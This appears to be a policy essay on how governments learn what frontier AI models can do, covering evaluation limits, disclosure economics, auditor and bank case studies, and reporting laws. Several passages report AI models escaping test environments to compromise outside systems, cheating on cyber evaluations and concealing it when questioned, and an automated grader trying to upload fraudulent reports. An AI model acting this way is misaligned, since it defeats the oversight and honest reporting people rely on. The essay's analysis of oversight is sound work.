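# How Governments Come to Know What Frontier AI Systems Can Do

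## What governments need to know, and why firms hold it

Frontier AI models are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. A few private firms build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in the United States, DeepSeek and Z.ai in China, and Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London and an American parent company. Governments use these models but also worry that other people could use them, chiefly for computer hacking and for making biological and chemical weapons. To act on that worry, officials need to know what a particular model can do. They have no general right to examine it in the United States or Britain, and if the firm has kept it for its own staff, they may not know it exists.

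Officials have already had to make decisions from this position. In the summer of 2026, the US government used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days, and OpenAI spent two weeks on a restricted release of GPT-5.6. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy 2026) points out that Anthropic's customers learned without warning that a government decision could cut off a critical supplier. Measures like these depend on a judgement of what the model can do, and the people best placed to make that judgement are the firm's own employees.

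For many earlier strategic technologies, the state held the knowledge itself. The US government ran the project that built the first nuclear weapons, so its own employees and contractors knew what the weapons could do. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) contrast this with frontier AI, where the government neither funded nor directed most of the development and private companies hold critical information about capabilities. They add that a firm may resist disclosing an advanced capability because competitors would learn of it, and may hesitate to report an incident because of the damage to its reputation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found "systemic opacity" in key areas of the industry.

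But firms also lack knowledge that governments have. A firm's staff can read everything their model writes about nuclear physics and still not know which parts would help a weapons designer, because that knowledge is secret. For this reason, as CSET notes, the US National Nuclear Security Administration evaluates Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks.

### Four kinds of knowledge

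Officials may want to know which models exist, what they can do, how well their safeguards work, and how the firm uses them in its own work. Answering one of these questions often doesn't answer the others.

The existence of a model matters even if nobody outside the firm can use it. Barnett (2026) explains in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, but the finished model runs on only a few. Its files are easy to copy, and a firm that deleted a dangerous model would struggle to prove that no copy remained. Officials therefore have more options if they learn of such a model during its training than if they learn of it afterwards.

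A model's capability is what it can do when skilled users try to get its best performance, whether or not it normally performs that well. Typical behaviour is a poor guide to capability because a hostile user will not stop at the first unhelpful answer.

Safeguards are the refusals, filters, monitoring and account checks that limit what users can get a model to do. They are separate from capability, so a model that can write working attack code may still refuse nearly every customer who asks for it. An official who knows only that the public product refuses has learned something about the risk from ordinary customers, but very little about what a thief could do with a stolen copy, since the firm's filters and account checks would not come with it.

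Internal deployment is a firm's use of a model in its own work, often before or without public release. Britain's AI Security Institute, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), described risks as "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". In mid-2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents of this kind, in which their research models had reached beyond their intended testing environments and compromised other organisations' computer systems. Holz, in *Who checks what AI can do?*, credits the firms for reporting this but observes that nobody outside them could discover, reproduce or verify what had happened.

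CSET's list of what policymakers need to understand also includes how a firm intends its model to behave. Secrecy is less of an obstacle here, since OpenAI and Anthropic both publish the documents that set out the behaviour they want.

### Why a failed test does not prove inability

An evaluation is a structured test of a model's capabilities or safeguards. To evaluate a capability, testers typically give the model a set of tasks with checkable results and count how many it completes. In cybersecurity, the test may take place in a cyber range, a simulated computer network where the model attempts a multi-step attack. The score depends on both the model and the testers, who choose the wording of the prompts, the software tools the model may use, the number of attempts, and the computing time for each attempt. Making these choices to draw out the model's best performance is called elicitation.

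The number of attempts can by itself change a test's result. If a model completes a certain attack in 2% of independent attempts, testers who allow it one attempt will almost always record a failure, but an attacker who allows it a hundred has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of at least one success. Even ten failures in a row are compatible, at the usual 95% level of confidence, with a true success rate as high as about one in four. These calculations account only for chance. If the prompts were clumsy, or the model lacked a tool that a real attacker would have given it, a thousand attempts would all have the same flaw.

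When a model fails a test, officials learn only that it did not do the task for those testers, with those tools, in that time. The failure does not establish an upper limit on what the model can do.

The result also goes out of date. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use "non-model gains" to mean capability improvements that do not depend on advances in the underlying model, and argue that these gains increasingly drive progress. If they are right, an unchanged model that fails a task in March may pass it in September because somebody has written better software around it.

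Successful results also need checking. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating by five frontier models during cyber tests and found it in all five, and that most of the models did not disclose it when questioned. A model that finds the answer by a forbidden shortcut gets credit for a skill it may not have, so testers have to read the record of what it did. Safeguard tests differ because one successful bypass does prove a weakness, whereas a week of failed attempts shows only that those particular people did not get past the filters.

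Methods for evaluating AI systems are still new. Bommasani and colleagues wrote in 2025 of a "lack of rigorous science of AI evaluation", and a post by Keller, Steed and Bergman, of the US government's testing centre, lists questions the field must settle before it matures. At the end of 2026, the centre was seeking comments through NIST, its parent agency, on draft practices for evaluating "uplift", the extra ability a user gains from an AI system. The comment period runs until February 2027.

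### The proposal that governments measure AI themselves

The idea of giving this work to the state goes back to *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021). Jess Whittlestone was at the University of Cambridge, and Jack Clark was at Anthropic, one of the firms that governments would later want to examine. They observed that governments manage an economy using regular figures such as inflation, but learned about AI by occasionally convening experts, which was too slow. They proposed that governments build a permanent capacity for measurement (gathering information that reduces uncertainty about a question) and monitoring (repeating the measurement to detect changes).

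They proposed that government staff test deployed systems for potential harms, follow research through publications and standard benchmarks, and assess how mature AI had become in areas of particular policy interest, such as medical diagnosis or cyberattack. Staff would also track the inputs to AI, above all computing power, to learn early who was likely to be building highly capable systems. One model for this programme was a 2019 study in which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, evaluated more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found that their performance differed significantly between demographic groups.

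Whittlestone and Clark were willing to let governments contract out parts of the work, but wanted the state to set the objectives and keep the core infrastructure, so that results would fit the decisions officials faced and the state would gain people able to analyse the technology and depend less on outsiders. They thought the plan would most naturally fail if a government paid for a "measurement body" that had no connection to the right departments and produced information that no one needed for a policy decision. To avoid this, they proposed starting with small pilot projects, each for an identified group of officials with a clear question.

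One assumption in the paper is now out of date. The two authors wrote in a footnote that governments would analyse what was commercially available and would not seek more information from firms than an ordinary customer could expect, though they allowed that industry and government might share confidential information about emerging security threats. This was reasonable when policymakers were worried about facial recognition, faked video and recommendation software, which were all already on the market. But a customer cannot test a model before its release or see how the firm uses it internally.

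Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are a partial exception, because a government can run them on its own machines without asking the developer. But in the AI Security Institute's measurements of cyber capability, two leading open models of 2026, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models from four to seven months earlier. A state that relied only on downloads would learn of new cyber capabilities that much later, and it would miss unreleased models.

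Governments have since built a good part of what the two authors wanted. Britain founded its institute in November 2023, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts ten other countries that have set up similar bodies. An international network of such bodies now publishes shared measurement practices, and NIST runs a consortium on AI evaluation.

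Whittlestone and Clark also predicted that if governments ignored their advice, the information gap between states and firms would widen, deployments would surprise policymakers, and lawmaking would be hurried and uninformed. Governments took much of the advice, so the prediction has not been cleanly tested. Still, the interventions of summer 2026 look hurried, and they came from a government that had been running a testing institute for more than two years.

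### The public bodies and the six routes

Four public bodies come up repeatedly in this subject. One is the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a directorate of the science and technology department that was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, but stress that it has no legal power to compel access and relies on firms' goodwill.

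Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST in the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. The Commerce Secretary announced its conversion into CAISI, which NIST (2025) said would make it industry's main point of contact in the government for testing. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, whose title is the centre's newest name. That name follows an order President Trump signed in September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026), but the centre did nearly all its published work as CAISI.

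The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act. Of the four, it has the clearest legal power to demand information from the firms that make the models.

In June 2026, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, a role in assessing frontier models. A group of agencies develops a classified benchmark of cyber capability, and the NSA's director decides which models pass the threshold and become "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The order rules out any mandatory licence. A firm can decline to hand over its model but, as Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out, it cannot opt out of the NSA's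 assessment. The White House finalised the voluntary framework in August but had still not released it in September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

Officials in these bodies and elsewhere learn about frontier models by six main routes:

- In a self-report, a firm gives its own account of a model, most often in a system card, the document in which it describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards at release.
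- In surveys and compulsory questions, officials choose what to ask and the firm answers, in some cases under a legal duty.
- In a consortium, firms and public agencies join one organisation to work out methods or exchange information.
- Through secondments, which are temporary postings of employees from a firm to a government body or the reverse, and through hiring, the state gains people who have seen the work from inside.
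- In testing by a public institute, government staff evaluate the model themselves, sometimes with pre-deployment access, meaning use of the model before its release.
- Computing power lets the state run large tests of its own, and records of training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations that went into training a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP) help officials to notice who may be building a frontier model.

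Private evaluators do similar work to the public institutes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for an industry of them, with deep access to non-public information, so that society doesn't have to rely on firms "grading their own homework" or rely entirely on governments' technical expertise. The auditors' findings still have to reach officials, usually through a firm's report or a public institute.

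### How to judge what a route delivers

Four questions apply to each route as a source of evidence: what it covers, how early it informs officials, who controls its content, and how anyone can check its accuracy.

Coverage includes both the kinds of information a government has and the range of firms it has information about. A record of training compute can show that a large model exists but not what safeguards it has. A system card that describes safeguards at length may still omit a stronger, unreleased model.

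How early a government needs to know depends on the decision it faces. Thirty days' notice before release may be enough to repair some vulnerable software, but it comes too late to affect whether the firm trains the model or what its staff have already done with it.

Control over content depends on who picks the questions, the model version and the wording of the result. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief on how outsiders could check developers' claims, notes that rules in the EU, the United States and China include self-reporting by developers, and holds that self-reporting does not replace external oversight. Firms also influence government tests, since under a voluntary agreement the firm decides which model to submit and on what terms.

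Accuracy is the hardest of the four to establish, because testers can't observe a model's true capability directly. They see only how it performs, and it may be able to perform better than anyone has yet gotten it to. Whether a model exists, or what a firm used it for last month, is recorded somewhere, but an estimate of capability has to be judged against something else, and there are three candidates.

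A government can check a firm's finding against a result reached another way. If a public institute separately reaches the same conclusion, confidence in the finding should rise, but the increase should be much smaller if the institute used the firm's own tasks and prompts, because any mistakes in them would affect both results.

Another check on an earlier test is a later, better one, with more attempts or stronger tools. As Goemans and colleagues note, a higher score in the later test may mean that the earlier testers did a poor job of drawing out the model's abilities, or that new tools have since added to what the model can do. Only a rerun with the old tools can show which explanation is right.

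The remaining yardstick is a real-world event, such as an intrusion into a computer system. Such an event is strong evidence that a model can do at least that much, and it does not depend on how a test was designed. The absence of such events is much weaker evidence that a model lacks the capability, since a capable model may have had no user who wanted to do harm, or the harm may have gone unnoticed. Outsiders also have to learn of an event before they can use it as evidence. They learned of the mid-2026 escapes because the three firms chose to describe them, so even that evidence was self-reported.

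## When firms report truthfully: theory and evidence from other industries

Governments depended on firms' own accounts of their products long before frontier AI existed. Economists have worked out when such accounts should be complete, and researchers have compared them with the truth in a few industries.

The theory starts from a hopeful result called "unraveling". If firms can prove what they say at no cost, and their audience treats silence as bad news, nearly all of them will disclose what they know even if no law requires it.

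### Why silence can be bad news

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analysed what he called a persuasion game, in which an informed party, such as a salesman or a regulated firm, chooses which facts to give a decision-maker, such as a buyer or a regulator. The informed party may withhold facts or be vague about them but cannot lie, because the decision-maker can check any claim. Sanford Grossman reached the same result in the same year.

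Suppose five sellers have products worth $20, $40, $60, $80 and $100. A buyer knows these values but can't tell which seller has which product. If everyone stays silent, the buyer will pay the average, $60. The sellers of the $80 and $100 products would lose money at that price, so they prove what they have. The buyer now knows that the silent sellers have the three cheaper products, and offers $40. The $60 seller then comes forward too, which lowers the offer to $30, and the $40 seller follows. Only the seller of the $20 product has no reason to speak, but the buyer can now work out what that product is worth.

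Vague statements don't help the seller either. If a seller proves only that a product is worth "at least $40", a sceptical buyer assumes the lowest value that fits the statement and pays $40. A regulator who followed this reasoning would assume the worst about every gap in a firm's report, and firms would respond by leaving no gaps.

On this view, laws that compel disclosure are an unnecessary expense. But Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, list eight assumptions behind the result and point out that it can fail if any one is false.

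### Where silence and vagueness pay

One assumption is that proof costs nothing. Suppose it costs $25, perhaps for a laboratory test. The $100 seller still gains by paying for it, and so does the $80 seller once the best product has left the silent group. But the $60 seller would keep only $35, less than the $40 the buyer offers for an unproven product. Three sellers therefore stay silent, and the $20 product sells for twice its value. Dranove and Jin see something like this among American hospitals, where highly ranked ones often advertise their rankings and average ones say nothing.

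For an AI firm, the security risk of disclosure may be a bigger drawback than the expense. To prove how much a model helps with a dangerous pathogen, the firm might have to publish tasks and answers that would help an attacker.

A firm can also gain by staying silent when the audience doesn't know whether it has the information. Suppose again that proof is free, but that there are now ten sellers. Five have tested their products. The other five have the same range of products but haven't tested them, so they can prove nothing. The buyer can't tell an untested seller from a tested one who is keeping quiet, so the tested sellers of the $20 and $40 products will now stay silent. The buyer, who expects this, will pay about $51 for a product from any of the seven silent sellers, since their average value is $360 ÷ 7. Even a fully sceptical buyer therefore overpays for the tested $20 and $40 products.

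An official reading a system card that leaves out chemical weapons is in the same position as this buyer, and can't tell whether the firm disliked its results or never ran the tests. The same problem can arise when a firm publishes results. In one version of Milgrom's game, the informed party reports the data that favour its case and holds back the rest. Officials who don't know how many tests a firm ran can't tell whether the ten in its report are all of them or the best ten of forty.

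Sometimes the firm itself doesn't have the information. A disclosure rule can't fix that, and may even discourage firms from finding out. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to publish whatever they found. Similarly, an AI firm that must report every dangerous capability it discovers has a reason to stop looking after the first reassuring result. Rules that require firms to report should therefore also require them to test, with some minimum standard of effort.

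The audience also has to act on its suspicions. Dranove and Jin note that restaurants have not usually shown customers their hygiene reports until the law required it. If an official cannot act on a missing result, the firm loses nothing by omitting it.

In all these examples, the seller wants everyone to think the product is better than it is. An AI firm, by contrast, can gain by overstating a capability to customers and understating it to a regulator. For example, customers will pay for a model that is good at finding flaws in software, but the same skill might lead a government to delay its release.

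If both audiences read the same document, the two temptations counteract each other, which makes honest reporting a little more likely. The firm can get around this by giving each audience a different measurement. Customers might see a code-repair score that engineers obtained with the best tools and many attempts, while officials see a network-attack score obtained with a plain prompt and a single attempt. Both scores could be accurate, and an official would have to ask how much effort went into each to detect the difference.

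Outside certifiers are the usual remedy for doubtful self-reports, but they have their own interests. Car owners in the United States choose who inspects their exhaust emissions, and an inspector known for easy passes can attract more business. Dranove and Jin report that many local authorities check inspectors with anonymous tests. Even when every certifier is honest, a seller can bias the results by choosing which ones to publish. If three evaluators rate a product 4, 5 and 6, and the seller publishes only the 6, the public gets an inflated rating.

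### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on certifiers comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which since 1996 has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. A private auditor visits three times a year and measures pollutants in the plant's air and water. The plant chose and paid the auditor. On paper, an auditor could lose its certification for a false report. But plants were paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, and a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the samples.

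In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state regulator to test a different arrangement. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to the new arrangement for two years and left the other 240 in the old one.

In the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks, at the same spot and by the same method. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched these back-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, and the most accurate half received 52,500.

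The researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of plants in the old system to learn how accurate the ordinary audits were. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, and had placed 73% of them just below it, at 75% to 100% of the limit. The back-checks found 59% of the plants above the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

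The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Some auditors worked in both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully in the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people. But some false reporting remained, as auditors in the new system still placed 39% of their particle readings just below the limit, while the back-checks found only 14% in that range.

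Pollution fell as well. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others, or 0.11 lower if the most extreme 1% of readings are capped. The reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to how the regulator enforced the limit. It seldom closed a plant that was slightly over, but when a reading was more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70% of cases, so an honest report was most likely to bring a penalty at the dirtiest plants.

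The researchers changed several things at once, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered. About 30% of plants in each group filed no audit in the first year, although the law required one. The trial also lasted only two years, and auditors might eventually have learned to collude with the people checking them.

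### Banks that supplied their own risk models

Gujarat's auditors at least used standard instruments. Banks are closer to the AI case, because a bank may build the instrument that regulators rely on. The international Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, let a bank use its own statistical models to estimate the probability that each borrower would default within a year. The lower the estimate, the less capital (shareholders' money) the bank had to hold against the loan. Supervisors examined each model before approving it, and the bank had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years.

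Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, compared these estimates with what borrowers actually did between 2008 and 2012. Of the 1,603 German banks in their data, only 45, mostly large ones, adopted the new approach. Supervisors approved the models for one group of loans at a time, in a process that could take five years. During those years, the same bank reported estimates for loans whose capital requirements depended on them and for loans whose requirements did not.

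Where the estimates affected how much capital the banks needed, the banks predicted an average default rate of 1.8%. The actual rate was between 2.1% and 3.0%, depending on the year. Where the estimates did not affect capital, the average prediction was 2.6% and the actual rate was between 1.9% and 2.6%. So the banks underestimated defaults on the loans where a low estimate saved them money, and slightly overestimated them on the rest. If regulators had used actual default rates for the first group, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital, an increase of 76%.

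The two groups might have contained different kinds of borrower, so Behn and colleagues also looked at firms that borrowed from two banks in the same year. Both banks were estimating the same firm's probability of default, so their figures should have been about the same. But banks whose capital requirements depended on the estimate put it 22% to 29% lower than banks whose requirements did not. Estimates also tended to be lower at banks that were short of capital. Yet the banks charged higher average interest on the loans whose risk they understated, which suggests that they knew these loans were risky.

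The source of the bias is harder to identify. Banks did not lower their existing estimates when loans moved to the new approach. The error was larger for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before. Behn and colleagues conclude that the reform changed banks' incentives, which in turn affected how well the models performed. They say their paper is not about outright fraud, so an inspector looking for falsified numbers might have found none.

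The models that supervisors had approved were better than the others at predicting which borrowers would default, but still underestimated the overall level of risk. In a later review, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025) favour simpler rules such as the leverage ratio, which compares a bank's capital with its total assets and leaves the bank less to estimate.

### Volkswagen and Boeing

Volkswagen's official emissions results were accurate but misleading, because its cars ran differently during tests. From 2009 the company sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised the official laboratory test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and the pattern of speeds. The software ran the pollution controls in full during a test but cut them back on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia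 University exposed the discrepancy in 2014 by driving the cars with portable instruments attached to the exhaust. Volkswagen gave regulators technical excuses for more than a year. It admitted in September 2015 that it had used the software, which was in about 11 million cars worldwide, after regulators threatened to withhold approval of its next models. An AI firm could make test results misleading in a similar way by submitting a version of a model, or a set of safeguards, that differs from what its customers get.

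The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises Boeing employees to do much of its certification work, and it had relied on the company's staff for much of its knowledge. The 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down without the pilot's command. Boeing first told the FAA that MCAS would act only in rare high-speed manoeuvres, then extended it to low speeds. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived an FAA group about this change. Prosecutors charged one of the pilots, and a jury acquitted him. The FAA group, which was responsible for training requirements, left MCAS out of its final report, and airlines left it out of their manuals and training. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, MCAS responded to false readings from a single sensor. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people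 in total. The FAA had ample legal power to ask about the software, but the officials who needed to ask did not know that it had changed.

### What carries over to AI

The finding from Gujarat about who chooses and pays the evaluator should also apply to AI. AI developers usually give outside evaluators non-public information under individually negotiated contracts, and according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. The paper recommends standard terms that would stop firms from shopping for a favourable auditor, and urges research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the firms. Gujarat's random assignment of auditors would be harder to copy, because the trial had 42 audit firms in its first year and hundreds of plants, whereas only a few firms build frontier models and few outsiders have the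 skills to test them.

Back-checks would work well for anything a firm records. Officials could pick a random sample of the tests in a system card and compare the published results with the original logs, including the model version and number of attempts. They could also check a firm's account of internal deployment against its usage records. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a "trust but verify" approach for California, partly because of experience with consumer products and energy, where regulation drew on industry's expertise but also needed independent checks of its safety claims.

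The link between honest reports and better behaviour is weaker in AI. Gujarat's regulator could cut off a plant's electricity, but Britain's AISI and its American counterpart cannot penalise a firm for what they find. A firm that regrets being candid can also decline to take part next time.

Back-checks would be much less useful for checking a model's maximum capability. The colleges in Gujarat could return to the same chimney within weeks and take a reading that settled the matter. German banks' predictions could be checked against actual defaults every year, yet the understatement persisted through all five years of the study. When a second team repeats an AI firm's test, a different score may reflect the testers' skill or tools rather than the firm's honesty.

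This also makes Gujarat's accuracy bonus hard to imitate. If a government paid evaluators for agreeing with a second team, both teams could earn the bonus while missing the same capability. It could instead pay for the highest score an evaluator can substantiate, which would discourage evaluators from stopping early, but nobody would know how much capability they had still missed. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the firm, but the paper judges that the top two levels are not yet feasible.

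The unraveling argument has a related weakness here. A firm can prove to its customers that a model can do something by having the model do it, but it has no equivalent way to prove to a regulator that a model cannot do something. If the regulator assumes the worst about whatever a firm hasn't proven, the maker of a harmless model looks no better than a competitor who stopped testing early, and has little reason to test further. To avoid this, the regulator has to credit firms for searching thoroughly, which requires seeing the prompts, tools and number of attempts behind each negative result.

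## What AI firms report about their own models

When a firm releases a frontier model, it usually publishes a system card, which can run to more than 200 pages. The card is most governments' main source of information on what the model can do. The firm can also use it to show how hard it looked for a dangerous capability before reporting that it found none.

### What a system card contains

A typical card first outlines how the firm trained the model. It then gives test results for capabilities the firm considers dangerous, such as hacking, help with biological weapons and the automation of AI research. Other chapters cover the safeguards and the model's behavior, including whether it deceives users or cheats on tasks. Some cards include short accounts by outside testers. The card also explains why the firm judged the release acceptable under its safety framework, a separate document that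 states which levels of capability call for stronger safeguards.

The firm chooses the tests and decides how much effort to put into each. In a summer 2026 cyber test, OpenAI let its models do far more reasoning on some attempts than its products allow, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. A system card could give the score at that setting or at the one customers get. The score with more reasoning is more useful to an official worried about a well-funded attacker.

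The choice of comparison also affects how capable a model appears. Suppose a model completes 10% of a set of simulated attacks, and each of the next five releases adds eight percentage points. In each model card, the firm can truthfully describe a modest gain over the previous model, although the last model completes 50%. Similarly, a statement that a model stayed below the firm's "high" threshold means little to a reader who doesn't know where the firm set the threshold.

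Firms also differ in when, and whether, they publish model cards. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its card about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one, saying it was not a frontier model.

Even a firm that wants to be accurate can be wrong about its own results. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, found that the models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). Firms also use AI models to grade other models' work. In October 2026, one of OpenAI's automated graders reportedly tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found in an evaluation (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). If the firm's staff don't catch such behavior, a false result can end up in a system card even if no one lied.

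### What the law requires

System cards were voluntary in the United States until 1 January 2026, when California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect. The act covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

Every covered developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model, with basic facts such as the model's intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and any part outsiders played in them. The law firm Goodwin (2025) notes that the developer can put all of this in a system card. "Catastrophic" here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The law does not specify which tests a firm must run or how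 much effort it must make.

Legislators left this open deliberately. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, explains that AI changes so quickly that early rules could lock in ineffective policies, while waiting could leave society exposed. SB 53 therefore relies on firms to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. Public bodies are supposed to check the firms' claims, but the report concludes that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

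SB 53 also gives the state some information about internal deployment. Large developers must send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the firm chooses, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Arnold and Llerena warn that such a duty, without a minimum standard for the assessments, gives firms a reason to skimp on them.

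A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or injury (Fisher Phillips). The report need only include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use (statute text, Counsel Stack). Officials may pass these reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but the public can't obtain them under the state's records law (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). From January 2027, Cal OES must publish an anonymised annual summary.

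New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on the same date, so nobody can yet judge how well it works. Legislators amended it in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Firms will have 72 hours to report an incident, and the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to write further rules. The final act does not require outside audits, though earlier drafts did, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

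The European Union asks for a fuller account. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if the developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, and requires the developer to assess and reduce that risk. Most leading Western developers have agreed to do this by following the safety chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), though Meta refused to sign. A signatory must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts the model on the European market. The report must justify the decision to release the model, describe the evaluations and how the firm elicited the model's abilities, and include random samples of the model's output from the tests. Officials can check these samples themselves for signs that the model cheated or made only a weak attempt. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine firms that break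 the AI Act's rules for these models.

China's requirement is older and covers different risks. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require a firm to carry out a security assessment before offering the public a service that could influence public opinion. The firm or its contractor tests the service with a bank of at least 2,000 questions and files the results with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, which can run its own tests before it accepts the filing. The national standard for these assessments mostly concerns what a chatbot may say about politics, discrimination and other people's rights, so a filing gives officials little information about whether the model can break into a computer network. The measures exempt models that a firm develops and uses without offering them to the public.

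| Document | Recipient | Trigger | Deadline | Maximum penalty | What stays confidential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 transparency report | The public | Release of a new frontier model | At or before release | $1 million per violation | Trade secrets and security details, which the firm may redact |
| SB 53 incident report | Cal OES | A critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | $1 million per violation | The report itself |
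| SB 53 internal-use summary | Cal OES | An assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or the firm's own reasonable schedule | $1 million per violation | The summary itself |
| RAISE Act incident report (from January 2027) | New York Department of Financial Services | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Not yet tested in practice |
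| EU Model Report | AI Office | Placing a model with systemic risk on the EU market | By release, or up to 15 working days later with an interim report | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The full report; firms publish a summary where needed |
| China's security assessment | Cyberspace Administration of China | Public launch of a service that could influence opinion | Before launch | Suspension of the service | The assessment; the regulator publishes a list of accepted services |

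Large firms face much higher maximum penalties in Europe than in California. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million in Europe, but at most $1 million per violation in California, which is 0.005% of its revenue.

### How complete the reports are

The broadest measure of what firms disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have compiled since 2023. For the 2025 edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a firm disclosed how much computing power it used to train its main model. The average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, xAI and Midjourney scored 14, and the large frontier developers were in the middle.

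Part of the fall from 58 to 40 occurred because the researchers introduced new indicators and added firms, including DeepSeek and xAI. The index also covers much that has little to do with dangerous capabilities, such as where training data came from. IBM's high score shows that a firm can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business, but IBM does not build frontier models, so it has fewer dangerous capabilities to describe.

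In 2023, leading AI firms made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to report publicly on their models' capabilities and limitations. In a second study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the commitments into a detailed scoring guide and searched for public evidence that each of 16 firms had kept them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. On the commitment to protect model files from theft, the average was only 17%, and 11 firms scored zero.

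A zero in this study means the researchers found no public evidence. A firm with excellent security that it never described would score the same as a firm with none. Both studies therefore measure how much firms disclose. Neither tested whether the disclosures were true, so an official could not conclude from a high score that a firm's published test results are accurate.

### Missing reports and misleading ones

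The first disputes under SB 53 came from a private watchdog, the Midas Project, which compares firms' published promises with what they do. OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including one on the danger of losing control of its models. In September 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not done so for its new Astra models, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*.

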